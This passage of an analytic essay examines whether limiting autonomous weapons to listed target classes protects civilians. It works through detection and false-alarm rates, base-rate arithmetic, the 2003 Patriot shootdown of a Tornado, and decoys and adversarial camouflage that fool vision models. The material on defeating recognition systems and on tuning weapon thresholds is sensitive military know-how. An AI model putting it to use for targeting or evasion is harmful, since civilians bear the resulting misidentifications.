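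A weapon can't tell an enemy T-72 from a friendly one by its appearance, because the same model looks the same whichever army owns it. A better camera or more training can't change that. Russia and Ukraine have both used T-72s in the current war, and their S-300 radars pose the same problem. The CAPTOR could ignore friendly submarines because they sounded different from hostile ones. An army that fights against its own type of tank needs some other information to tell the two sides' tanks apart.

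A weapon could use the letters, stripes or flags that armies paint on their vehicles to identify them, but mud can cover these markings, they may be too small to read from the air, and the enemy can copy them. A weapon that may attack any T-72 without a friendly marking could kill a friendly crew if mud hides the marking on their tank. Allowing it to attack only T-72s with an enemy marking avoids this, but the enemy can then protect its tanks by painting over the marking.

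Commanders can also restrict attacks to areas beyond a line that their own troops have not crossed. This works while the front is stable and somebody keeps the line up to date. It becomes dangerous when their own tanks advance, retreat or get lost.

A weapon with data on the positions of friendly vehicles could avoid those vehicles instead of whole areas. A speaker at the ICRC meeting described a precedent in air defence, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells fired at bases. The system receives constant updates on the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft and uses them to calculate where it may fire. But a drone that has lost its radio link would have only the positions loaded before launch, which are soon out of date for moving tanks.

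Finally, a weapon can send an electronic query that friendly vehicles answer automatically. Jenzen-Jones reports that the latest Russian sensor-fuzed munitions can work with such a system. An answer is good evidence that a vehicle is friendly, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the equipment may be broken or switched off, and civilian vehicles don't carry it. The weapon therefore still has to recognise the class of vehicle.

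### Results with drone images

Recent published tests mostly report average precision, a score from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the model's box sufficiently overlaps the box a person drew. Average precision combines precision at many confidence thresholds, from strict ones that miss many objects to loose ones that find more.

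Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a small YOLO model on KIIT-MiTA, a set of 1,700 drone images with seven classes of object (artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle). The model scored 60 with greyscale images, 68 with "thermal" images, 69 with slight fog and blur, and 70 with "night vision". With the "thermal" images, about a quarter of its detections were wrong and it missed more than a third of the objects.

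We can learn little about real nights or real thermal cameras from the differences between these conditions, because the researchers made the thermal and night images by changing the colours and contrast of ordinary photographs. In their thermal version, a pale roof looks hot and a warm engine under a dark bonnet looks cold. A real thermal camera would record the engine's heat, and a real night photograph would contain less detail than a daytime one with a green tint.

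Liezenga and colleagues used real military footage, but their models had no military training. The footage comes from 80 videos recorded in France and Norway, some in snow or rain, and includes T-62 and T-72 tanks, BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicles, howitzers, cars and vans. It isn't public, so none of the models could have trained on it. The researchers tested eight families of models as downloaded, and again after extra training on drone pictures of Chinese cities. They used only two classes, "person" and "vehicle". These were the best scores when a box had to overlap the correct one by at least half:

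| Training | Filmed from the air | Filmed from the ground |
|---|---|---|
| As downloaded | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| Extra training on drone pictures of cities | 27.1 | 21.9 |

The extra training improved recognition from the air but worsened it from the ground. An object's size in the image mattered even more. On a stricter version of the score, the highest result was 59 for large objects and, from a different model, 8 for small ones, which measured less than about 32 by 32 pixels. From the air, no model reached 10 for small objects. Vehicles appear smaller in pictures from a drone that flies higher to search a wider area, so it will recognise them less reliably unless it has a better lens.

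These scores somewhat understate what the models could do. Some detections scored lower because the model's box left out the tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter for simply finding the tank. All the aerial footage came from France and all the ground footage from Norway, so the gap in scores between the two views may partly reflect differences between the locations.

Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. The higher scores on KIIT-MiTA fit that conclusion, but the two tests differ too much to compare directly, and Shuvo's model had an advantage because its training and test pictures came from the same collection. Armed forces with large private collections of combat footage can probably do better than either team. Liezenga's team left large models that combine vision and language for later work.

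For a target-class limit, the most important result would be how often a model labels a civilian vehicle as military. Liezenga and colleagues could not measure this because they had merged tanks, cars and vans into one class. Shuvo and colleagues had a class for tanks and a general one for vehicles, but none specifically for civilian vehicles.

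## How often would a limited weapon strike the wrong thing?

Suppose a weapon's makers tested it on civilian vehicles and found that its recognition model mistook 1% of them for tanks. A commander could not tell from that figure alone what share of the weapon's attacks would hit civilian vehicles, because the share also depends on how many tanks and how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

### The same weapon in different places

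Suppose a weapon limited to attacking tanks examines every vehicle once in an area with 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles. If it correctly identifies 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks, it will accept an average of 4.5 tanks and 2 civilian vehicles as targets. Civilian vehicles would therefore make up 2 of the 6.5 accepted targets, or 31%.

If four of the tanks drive away, the weapon will accept an average of 0.9 tanks and the same 2 civilian vehicles, so 69% of the accepted targets are wrong. The weapon itself works exactly as before. The general rule is:

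wrong share = (civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate) ÷ (civilian vehicles × false-alarm rate + tanks × detection rate)

The share of attacks that go wrong depends partly on how common each kind of object is. Ignoring this and concluding from "1%" that about 1% of attacks will go wrong is the base-rate fallacy.

The makers can raise the threshold. Suppose the weapon then accepts only 60% of tanks and 0.1% of civilian vehicles:

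| Tanks present | Threshold | Tanks accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Original | 4.5 | 2 | 31% |
| 1 | Original | 0.9 | 2 | 69% |
| 5 | Stricter | 3 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 1 | Stricter | 0.6 | 0.2 | 25% |

The stricter threshold is much safer, but it makes the weapon miss an average of 2 of the 5 tanks, up from 0.5. A commander who has to stop all five will need more flights, and each one could hit a civilian vehicle.

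If all the tanks have left the area, every target the weapon accepts is wrong, whatever the threshold. The tanks could easily have left if the report of them is a few hours old.

It also matters whether the 1% applies to each vehicle or to each look at a vehicle. A loitering munition may pass over the same parked van many times. If every look carried an independent 1% risk, the weapon would have an 18% chance of accepting the van at least once in 20 looks. But a van that doesn't resemble a tank on the first pass probably won't on the second, so the true figure should be between 1% and 18%.

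### One warhead, one attack

Many loitering munitions can attack only once, so the search ends with the first object they accept. In the early 2000s, when American military laboratories were developing several munitions of this kind, engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology worked out the odds. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derived a formula that amounts to this:

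chance of hitting a false target = f ÷ (f + t) × (1 − e^(−(f + t)A))

- A is the area searched, in square kilometres.
- t is the number of real targets per square kilometre that the weapon would accept, which is the density of real targets multiplied by the detection rate.
- f is the number of false targets per square kilometre that the weapon would accept, which is their density multiplied by the false-alarm rate.
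- e is a mathematical constant, about 2.718.

The term e^(−(f + t)A) is the chance that the weapon searches the whole area without accepting anything. Subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that the weapon attacks something. The fraction f ÷ (f + t) is the share of those attacks that hit a false target.

Suppose the 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles are spread over 50 square kilometres. There are then 0.1 tanks and 4 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, so with the original threshold t is 0.09 and f is 0.04. The formula gives these results for searches of different sizes:

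| Area searched | Hits a civilian vehicle | Hits a tank | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km² | 7% | 16% | 77% |
| 5 km² | 15% | 33% | 52% |
| 50 km² | 31% | 69% | Under 1% |

A smaller search area makes a wrong strike less likely, but only because the weapon attacks less often. When it does attack, the chance that it hits a civilian vehicle is still 31%. To lower that chance, the user has to pick an area with more tanks or fewer civilian vehicles.

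The results are much worse if the tanks have left (t = 0), because there is no tank for the weapon to hit first. A search of the full 50 square kilometres then ends in a strike on a civilian vehicle 86% of the time, compared with 18% for a search of 5 square kilometres. A tight limit on the search area is therefore especially valuable when the intelligence is wrong.

Kish and colleagues also calculated how much reducing wrong strikes would lower the chance of hitting the real target. In one example, a single target is hidden among an average of 25 false ones. With the threshold that gives the best chance of hitting the target, the weapon hits it 54% of the time and a false target 32% of the time. Capping wrong strikes at 20% lowers the success rate only to 48%.

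Kish and colleagues then let the threshold change during the flight. Without a cap on wrong strikes, the weapon does best if it accepts increasingly doubtful objects as time runs out and, near the end, attacks anything it meets. They call this a "go for broke" tactic. In their example, varying the threshold improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4% over a fixed one. A rule that listed the permitted classes but did not cover thresholds might not clearly prohibit this design.

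The formula assumes that targets stay still and that real and false targets are scattered at random across the area. But traffic bunches up at junctions, in car parks and in convoys, so a commander who uses the average density for a whole district will underestimate the danger at its busiest crossroads.

The formula also treats errors as independent. Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, explains why this is not strictly true when several weapons search the same area. He imagines three kinds of false target, which fool a weapon 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10% when weighted by how common each kind is. But if one weapon has already mistaken an object for a target, a second weapon has a 14.5% chance of making the same mistake, because the object probably belongs to a kind that is easily confused with the target.

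Making a second weapon confirm the target before either attacks is a weaker safeguard if the two weapons' errors are correlated. In Jacques's example, both weapons would misidentify 1% of the objects if their errors were independent, but 1.45% with the correlation he describes. Two weapons with the same software and a similar view could make the same mistakes much more often, so Jacques recommends sending them in from different directions.

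### Fewer civilians or better software

Because f is a density multiplied by an error rate, reducing either one reduces f. In the example, reducing either civilian traffic from 200 vehicles to 20 or the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers the chance of a wrong strike over the full 50 square kilometres from 31% to about 4%. If the makers can achieve the lower false-alarm rate only by raising the threshold, the weapon will also miss more tanks, whereas keeping it away from civilian traffic doesn't have that effect.

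Jacques likewise writes that a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert will attack far fewer false targets than one looking for a command van around a motorway junction. He says earlier analyses had found this rate of false attacks to be the most important influence on whether such weapons succeed. Even if a weapon attacked no false targets in an empty desert, that would not show it was safe to use around the junction.

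Limits on area and on the presence of civilians therefore prevent some of the mistaken strikes that people might credit the class limit with preventing. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability (how often a system fails) from predictability (how well people can foresee its performance in a particular situation). It argues that limits on a weapon's task, area, time and surroundings improve predictability. On a short stretch of road, for example, a commander can count the cars and estimate f. A treaty that fixed only the list of targets would allow f to be a hundred times higher on one road than on another.

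### Error rates change with the surroundings

So far the detection and false-alarm rates have been fixed numbers. But engineers measure them in tests, and they can be very different elsewhere. Some of the clearest published evidence of this comes from radar images of vehicles.

As early as 1996, Keydel, Lee and Moore pointed out in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that software which compares images with measured examples can handle only the situations those examples cover. MSTAR, the American collection of images of military vehicles, later became the standard test, and recognition models now correctly identify about 99% of its vehicles. But in the usual version of the test, the training and test images come from almost the same angle: the radar looks down at 17 degrees in one set and 15 in the other.

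In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a modern network on MSTAR and got 99.1% accuracy. Shaya then blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around it, and trained the network again. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The network had learned to recognise the ground, which looked similar in the training and test images of each vehicle. Shaya notes that other researchers had warned about this in 2004 and 2005.

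*ATRNet-STAR* presents airborne radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of place. In one experiment, ten recognition methods were trained on images from sandy ground and bare soil, then tested on images from a city, a factory site and woodland. The best method got 33.6% right, and the others all got less than 30%. When the training and test images came from the same mix of places, the top score was 96.4%, but the method that achieved it got only 19.5% in the new places. Four other methods did better there, so a buyer who chose software by its score in familiar conditions would have passed over them.

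Some changes did less damage. In the *ATRNet-STAR* tests, the best method was still right 89.2% of the time when the radar frequency band changed. Changing the viewing angle had a far larger effect, and models trained on images taken at 15 degrees were right at most 21.3% of the time at 60 degrees.

When Shaya made the same change of place with his own network, its accuracy dropped from 96.8% to 22.8%. Accuracy rose to 30.8% when he trained and tested the network on the vehicles alone, so the backgrounds had caused some of the errors. He also varied the viewing angle while keeping the amount of training data constant. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

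Another of his experiments is closer to the problem of a target list. Shaya trained the network on images of 30 vehicle types from the test angle and of ten other types only from a different angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network recognised the ten types only 9% of the time and mislabelled 89.5% of their images as one of the 30. It recognised the 30 types 69% of the time, so a user who checked only those would have missed the problem. An army with many pictures of enemy tanks and few of local farm machinery might likewise end up with a model that labels tractors as tanks. Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst if the library has no example from a similar angle. A weapon without an operator could call off the attack instead.

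These percentages are not false-alarm rates for a weapon, because the models had to identify which of 40 civilian vehicles they were shown, and confusing two saloon cars would do no harm under a tanks-only list. Armed forces can also train models on data from many more places than these researchers did. But the results are strong evidence that a rate measured in one place may not hold in another. If the detection rate in the earlier example fell to 60% and the false-alarm rate rose to 5%, the weapon would accept 3 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles as targets, so 77% of its targets would be wrong.

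A weapon's confidence score may stay high when a change in conditions makes it less accurate. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well in perfect conditions but very badly after a subtle change. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A minimum confidence threshold gives little protection in such a case, because the wrong answers pass it too. An enemy can also change the conditions on purpose, and a software update can change the error rates even if the surroundings stay the same.

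### The Tornado over Kuwait

An object can match the profile of a class it doesn't belong to. In March 2003, an American Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait at night and had just begun to descend. The Patriot's radar display showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe query, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen.

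The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other features, including the lack of an answer to the query. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, says the criteria were "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The descending Tornado met these criteria. The inquiry board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

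Anti-radiation missiles are military by nature, so a lawyer would have little reason to object to listing them as targets. The problem was that the target profile was wide enough to include a friendly jet. But with a narrower profile, the battery might have failed to recognise a missile that nobody expected Iraq to have.

The board listed several other contributing factors. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, probably a power failure. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other aircraft in the area. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused on generic threats, not Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as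 its flight path changed.

Tighter criteria alone might therefore not have saved the aircraft. Caplin (2004), then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss had no single cause, and listed the wide criteria, the equipment fault and the rules for opening fire as factors. US Central Command put more weight on the fault. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), its investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's equipment and found that the crew that fired had followed their procedures.

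The figures for the whole war illustrate the base-rate problem. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), by a US Army researcher, reports that American Patriot units made 11 engagements in all, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The aircraft were the Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classed as a ballistic missile. These two mistakes amount to about one in every 20,000 coalition flights, but they made up 18% of the engagements.

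That rate is only a rough guide, because many of the flights probably never came near a Patriot and others may have passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even very unlikely failures could lead to a shootdown.

The crew decided to fire, so the Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon. The Ministry of Defence describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was working largely on its own, without a direct link to its headquarters. But the crew relied on the computer's classification, and an autonomous weapon with the same profile would have had the same basis for attacking.

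### Would people make fewer mistakes?

Human crews also misidentify targets, as the American F-16 pilot did when he fired on a Patriot radar. A fair test of a limited weapon compares its error rate with that of the people who would otherwise choose the targets.

Some data exist for Maven, an American system that analyses satellite and drone images to help people find targets. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The article gives no human figure for those conditions, though people would presumably do worse in them too. Newer software has probably narrowed the gap, but even the analysts were wrong about one object in six, a high error rate for deciding what to attack.

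These overall scores also don't separate false alarms, the errors that matter most to civilians, from missed targets. The base-rate arithmetic applies to people as well. A crew that mistook 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks and recognised 90% of the tanks would do no better than the weapon in the first example. To settle whether crews or weapons are safer, researchers would have to show both the same civilian traffic and count the false alarms of each.

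People can also cause a wrong strike without misrecognising anything. On the first day of the US-Iran war in 2026, a cruise missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. Air Force Times reports that former military officials blamed outdated information that people had entered and failed to correct. The Pentagon had not yet given an official explanation. If those officials are right, the missile accurately hit the coordinates it was given, where the school building had once been part of a military compound. A list of target classes for autonomous weapons would not prevent this kind of error.

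People have some advantages that an error rate may not capture. A crew that knows the tanks left an hour ago can be more suspicious of a doubtful shape, while a weapon with a fixed threshold will judge it the same way as before. The ICRC argued in 2019 that image-recognition software doesn't understand context and makes mistakes that a person never would. Newer models can take in more of a scene, so the difference may be smaller now.

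Software mistakes are also more likely to repeat. A thousand weapons with the same model may all mistake the same type of tractor for a tank, while human crews would probably disagree about it. Crews can share a weakness too, though. Hawley found that the Patriot community had taught its crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft and missiles, but the crews' training did not cover this.

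Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving the crews more control. That helps only if the crews have enough time and information to judge for themselves. The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it. Their approval was therefore a much weaker check than a separate look at the aircraft would have been.

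## What do decoys and disguises do to the limit?

An enemy who knows that a weapon attacks only tanks can set out decoy tanks or disguise real ones. The ICRC lists deception among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Error rates measured on a test range without decoys will therefore be lower than those in war.

Deception can lead to three kinds of mistake, each of which harms different people. If the weapon strikes an empty dummy, the attacker wastes a weapon and the enemy loses only the dummy. Civilians are harmed only if they are close to it. If the weapon ignores a disguised tank, the attacker's own troops may have to face that tank later. The target-class limit exists mainly to prevent the third mistake, striking a civilian vehicle that resembles a listed target, because the victims are people who probably had no part in the deception.

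Some objects act as decoys by accident. Many towns in Ukraine and Russia display a Soviet tank on a plinth as a war memorial, and a weapon that relies on a camera could easily classify such a tank as a target.

### The tanks of Kosovo

In 1999, NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, and many of their targets were army vehicles in Kosovo. A pilot who took part recalled in an article for NDU Press (2019), an American military publisher, that decoys multiplied as the war went on. When it ended, people disagreed widely about what the aircraft had hit:

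| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Yugoslav army, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

NATO's figure of 93 came from a review of 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. According to *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* (Castle, 1999), investigators found 26 wrecks on the ground and accepted 67 more strikes based on other evidence, such as cockpit video. They classed 19 reports as duplicates and nine as strikes on decoys, and could not confirm the remaining 60.

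The dispute was mostly about the 67 strikes without a wreck. NATO argued that the Yugoslav army had taken its damaged tanks away, and cited tracks left by dragged tanks as evidence. *True Blue*, a 2000 article by a former Air Force consultant, published by the Air & Space Forces Association, defended this account and said that the army used about a hundred heavy transporters. *Disjointed War*, a 2002 study by the research institute RAND, was more sceptical. It reported that the army had few such transporters and that weapons specialists who inspected the sites had found no drag marks. RAND concluded that the true damage remained uncertain but that the strikes had probably destroyed few vehicles completely. Yugoslavia's declarations under an arms-control agreement show a fall of only nine tanks, from 1,025 to 1,016, although RAND warned that the declarations could not replace a damage assessment.

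Decoys explain only a small part of the gap between the counts, at least on NATO's figures. They made up nine of the 181 tank reports, or 5%, and the Air & Space Forces Association's article lists 25 among 1,102 validated strikes of all kinds. These are minimum figures, because some of the 60 unconfirmed reports may also have involved dummies. The pilots generally flew at medium altitude to avoid air defences, and cloud often hid the ground, so the figures are weak evidence of how often a low-flying drone with a modern camera would mistake a dummy for a real target.

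### Wood, plastic and tyres in Ukraine

In August 2022, Ukrainian forces were using wooden replicas of American rocket launchers, according to a Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald. Russian drones spotted the replicas and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired cruise missiles at the replicas. A Ukrainian official said the replicas had drawn at least ten missiles within a few weeks. People were choosing the targets, so this is evidence that decoys can deceive human operators too.

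Russia also uses dummies. *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (Militarnyi, 2026), drawing on The Telegraph's reporting, describes inflatable tanks, aircraft and air-defence systems on sale in China, some of the aircraft for a few hundred dollars. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that deliveries to Russia are growing. Nobody has published a reliable total. The Telegraph found imports worth at least 10 billion roubles under the relevant customs code, but the code also covers civilian inflatables such as sports equipment.

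A decoy's position can matter as much as its appearance. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)*, from December 2026, describes Russian troops leaving dummy launchers in plain view near much better hidden real ones. A drone that attacks the first object matching its target list would probably hit the dummy.

Russian troops have also set up false firing positions with mannequins to distract drones that use machine vision, according to UNN's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026). A weapon limited to military equipment should ignore mannequins, just as it should ignore soldiers.

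Dummies can also make defence more expensive. Maurin's *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) cites media reports that about half the drones in Russian attacks on Ukraine were unarmed decoys. Each carries a reflector that makes it look like an armed drone on radar. The decoys cost less than $10,000 each, whereas a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Ukraine has responded partly with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500. Maurin founded a company that makes decoys, so he has an interest in their success, but he writes that he is proposing their effect on automated recognition and has not observed it.

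Other measures make real equipment harder to recognise. In 2023, Russian crews began laying car tyres on the wings of bombers. DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing at one Arctic base. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to identify an aircraft from above (The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, 2024). She gave no figure for the effect. Russian troops also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, which might attract a weapon that failed to recognise the tyre-covered aircraft.

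Since 2024, some Russian tanks have had large metal sheds welded to their hulls. The sheds mainly protect against small drones, but they also hide the turret and most of the outline that a recognition model would use to identify a tank.

### Imitating a radar

A wooden radar would not attract a Harpy, because it transmits nothing. To lure the weapon, the enemy needs a decoy emitter, a transmitter that imitates a real radar's signals from somewhere else. The decoy need not look like a radar, since the Harpy has no camera. A crude imitation may fool a seeker that checks only the frequency band, but the enemy needs a more faithful copy if the seeker compares signals with a detailed library. If the copy is good enough, the seeker cannot reject it without also rejecting the real radar.

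The hardware limit still works against this trick, since a lorry that emits no signal cannot trigger an attack. But a house could be in danger if someone puts a decoy emitter on its roof or in its garden.

Decoy emitters can also let a crew keep its real radar switched off while the weapon attacks something cheaper. But in Kosovo, according to Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), NATO's jamming of early-warning radars sometimes forced Serb missile crews to switch on the radars that guided their missiles, which exposed them to attack by HARM missiles.

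### How far altered appearance reduces detection

Researchers have measured the effect of altered appearance mostly with printed patterns. A computer adjusts the pattern until a recognition model gives low scores to objects that carry it. The best outdoor evidence comes from Du and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put printed patterns on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a building and a drone, at heights of 40 and 60 metres. The model's average score for a white car was 80% lower with the pattern than without it when the car was parked in the shade on a street, but only 25% lower when the same car was in a sunny car park.

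Du's team had complete access to the model, which an enemy would not normally have. But they point out that an enemy could get it if the weapon's makers used openly available software, or if someone reverse-engineered the software.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) digitally added patterns to aerial pictures of vehicles. A pattern designed against the vehicle-detection model cut its average precision from 56 to 6. A random pattern on the vehicle's roof cut it to 20, so much of the drop required no knowledge of the model. This makes it more plausible that tyres on an aircraft's wing could work as a disguise, although nobody has published a comparable test with tyres.

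Camouflage that looks more ordinary can also work in simulation. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer dressed computer-generated people in splinter patterns made from normal camouflage colours. Average precision fell from 70 to 26 in the best case, and the patterns also worked against models the researchers had not used to design them. Repainting the patterns in different colours removed most of the effect, so faded paint or mud might do the same.

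Tests with physical models are more realistic than simulations but less realistic than field tests. In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 model car succeeded in 66% to 73% of attempts, depending on the type of recognition model. The success rate was higher in simulation. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that every camouflaged model car in its physical test scored below the detection threshold, but the test used only a few pictures.

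These experiments measured how well a pattern hides an object. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) also tested whether a pattern could make a hostile uncrewed boat look harmless. A printable pattern on the hull hid the boat from one camera model in 6 of 33 pictures (about 18%) and from another in 8 of 35 (about 23%), but never made either model label it a harmless vessel. A pattern made without access to the model hid the boat in at most 17% of pictures.

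The evidence that disguises cause weapons to miss real targets is fairly strong, although the size of the effect varies a lot. None of these experiments measured how often weapons misidentify civilian vehicles as tanks once the enemy starts using dummies and disguises.

### Twenty dummies among the tanks

In the earlier example, the weapon accepted an average of 4.5 of the 5 tanks and 2 of the 200 civilian vehicles. Suppose the enemy adds 20 dummy tanks made of wood or plastic, and the weapon accepts 70% of them. It now accepts an average of 20.5 objects, of which 14 are dummies, so 68% of its attacks would hit dummies. But it still accepts 2 civilian vehicles for every 4.5 real tanks.

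If a weapon with one warhead searches the whole area, the dummies cut its chance of hitting a civilian vehicle on each flight from 31% to about 10%, because it usually hits a dummy first. But the commander now needs about 4.6 weapons for each tank hit, up from 1.4, if every weapon faces the same mix of objects. Sending that many brings the number of civilian vehicles hit per tank back to its earlier level.

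This calculation counts only the objects the weapon aims at. If 4 of the 20 dummies stand next to houses, the weapon will strike an average of 2.8 of them, and each strike could kill people in the houses. For every 4.5 tanks hit, the number of strikes that endanger civilians would then rise from 2 to 4.8.

Disguising tanks can raise the ratio of civilian vehicles to tanks hit, even if the enemy uses no dummies. If disguises halve the detection rate to 45%, the weapon accepts 2.25 tanks and the same 2 civilian vehicles as targets, so the number of civilian vehicles hit per tank doubles. The commander may then ask for a lower threshold to find the disguised tanks. If this raises the detection rate to 70% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the weapon would accept 3.5 tanks and 10 civilian vehicles, or nearly 3 per tank.

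Widening the list could be even worse. Suppose the enemy disguises tanks as lorries, the commander adds lorries to the list, and 40 of the 200 civilian vehicles are lorries. If the model can't distinguish army lorries from civilian ones and accepts 90% of both as targets, it will accept 36 civilian lorries. Commanders also face pressure to widen the list when enemy troops start using vehicles that are not on it.

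Dummies alone mostly cause the attacker to waste weapons. The danger to civilians grows when the enemy puts dummies near homes or when the attacker responds to dummies by loosening the limit.

### Does a second sensor restore the limit?

A wooden tank has no engine, so designers could require a target to match in both appearance and heat. This would also protect the memorial on its plinth. Suppose a heat sensor accepts 95% of the tanks, 10% of the dummies and 30% of the civilian vehicles, and that its errors are independent of the camera's. The results for the same area depend on how the weapon combines the two:

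| Rule for attacking | Tanks accepted | Dummies accepted | Civilian vehicles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera match only | 4.5 | 14 | 2 |
| Camera and heat must both match | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Both must match, but the dummies are heated | 4.3 | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Either match is enough | 5 | 14.6 | 61 |

Requiring both matches works very well against unheated dummies and rules out few real tanks. Heating the dummies removes most of that benefit if the heat sensor then accepts 90% of them. Militarnyi reports that the Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises inflatables that imitate the heat and radio signatures of real equipment, though this is a seller's claim and not a test result. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable aircraft alone would not be convincing and that decoys had to imitate signatures and patterns of activity. Better sensors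 should at least make convincing dummies more expensive.

The second sensor still protects civilian vehicles after the enemy has heated the dummies, which matters more for the purpose of the limit than rejecting dummies does. But the table probably overstates this protection, because the two sensors' errors are unlikely to be independent. The civilian vehicles that look most like tanks are often heavy machines with large, warm engines. If the heat sensor accepted 80% of the civilian vehicles that the camera had wrongly accepted, the weapon would accept 1.6 of them, compared with 2 using the camera alone.

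Requiring every sensor to match also gives the enemy more ways to hide. Crews can let a tank cool down, cover it or switch off a radar, and the weapon won't attack if even one sensor fails to match. A commander who keeps missing targets may prefer a weapon that attacks when either sensor matches, which finds every tank in the example but also accepts 61 civilian vehicles as targets. Both designs use the same sensors and the same list, so an inspector would have to look at the software to tell them apart.

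Disagreement between sensors can help a defender detect a disguised object. *When appearance and motion disagree*, a study of uncrewed boats, assumes that the defender's system already flags any radar track without a matching camera detection. The system would therefore flag a boat that the pattern hides from the camera but not from radar. The flag shows that something is there, but not what it is. A person can then take a closer look, but a weapon that follows a strict whitelist has to leave the object alone.

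Extra sensors add cost and weight, which matters most for cheap drones that armies expect to lose in large numbers. Makers also have to test the sensors together against the dummies and conditions the weapon will face.

### Permitted ruses and feigned protection

The law of war allows most of this deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I permits ruses, and its examples include camouflage and decoys. Inflatable tanks, tyres on a bomber and false radar signals are lawful in themselves. But each side must take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, so placing a dummy beside an occupied block of flats, for example, can be unlawful.

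The same article prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intention of betraying that trust. Soldiers commit it if they pretend to be civilians to get close and open fire. The law also prohibits misusing the red cross emblem, so painting it on an ammunition lorry is unlawful even if nobody dies.

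Lawyers generally accept that an army may paint a bunker to look like a barn, but a rocket launcher disguised as a civilian lorry comes much closer to perfidy if its crew fires while it is disguised. Such disguises also endanger real civilian lorries, because they give the enemy a reason to add lorries to its list of targets.

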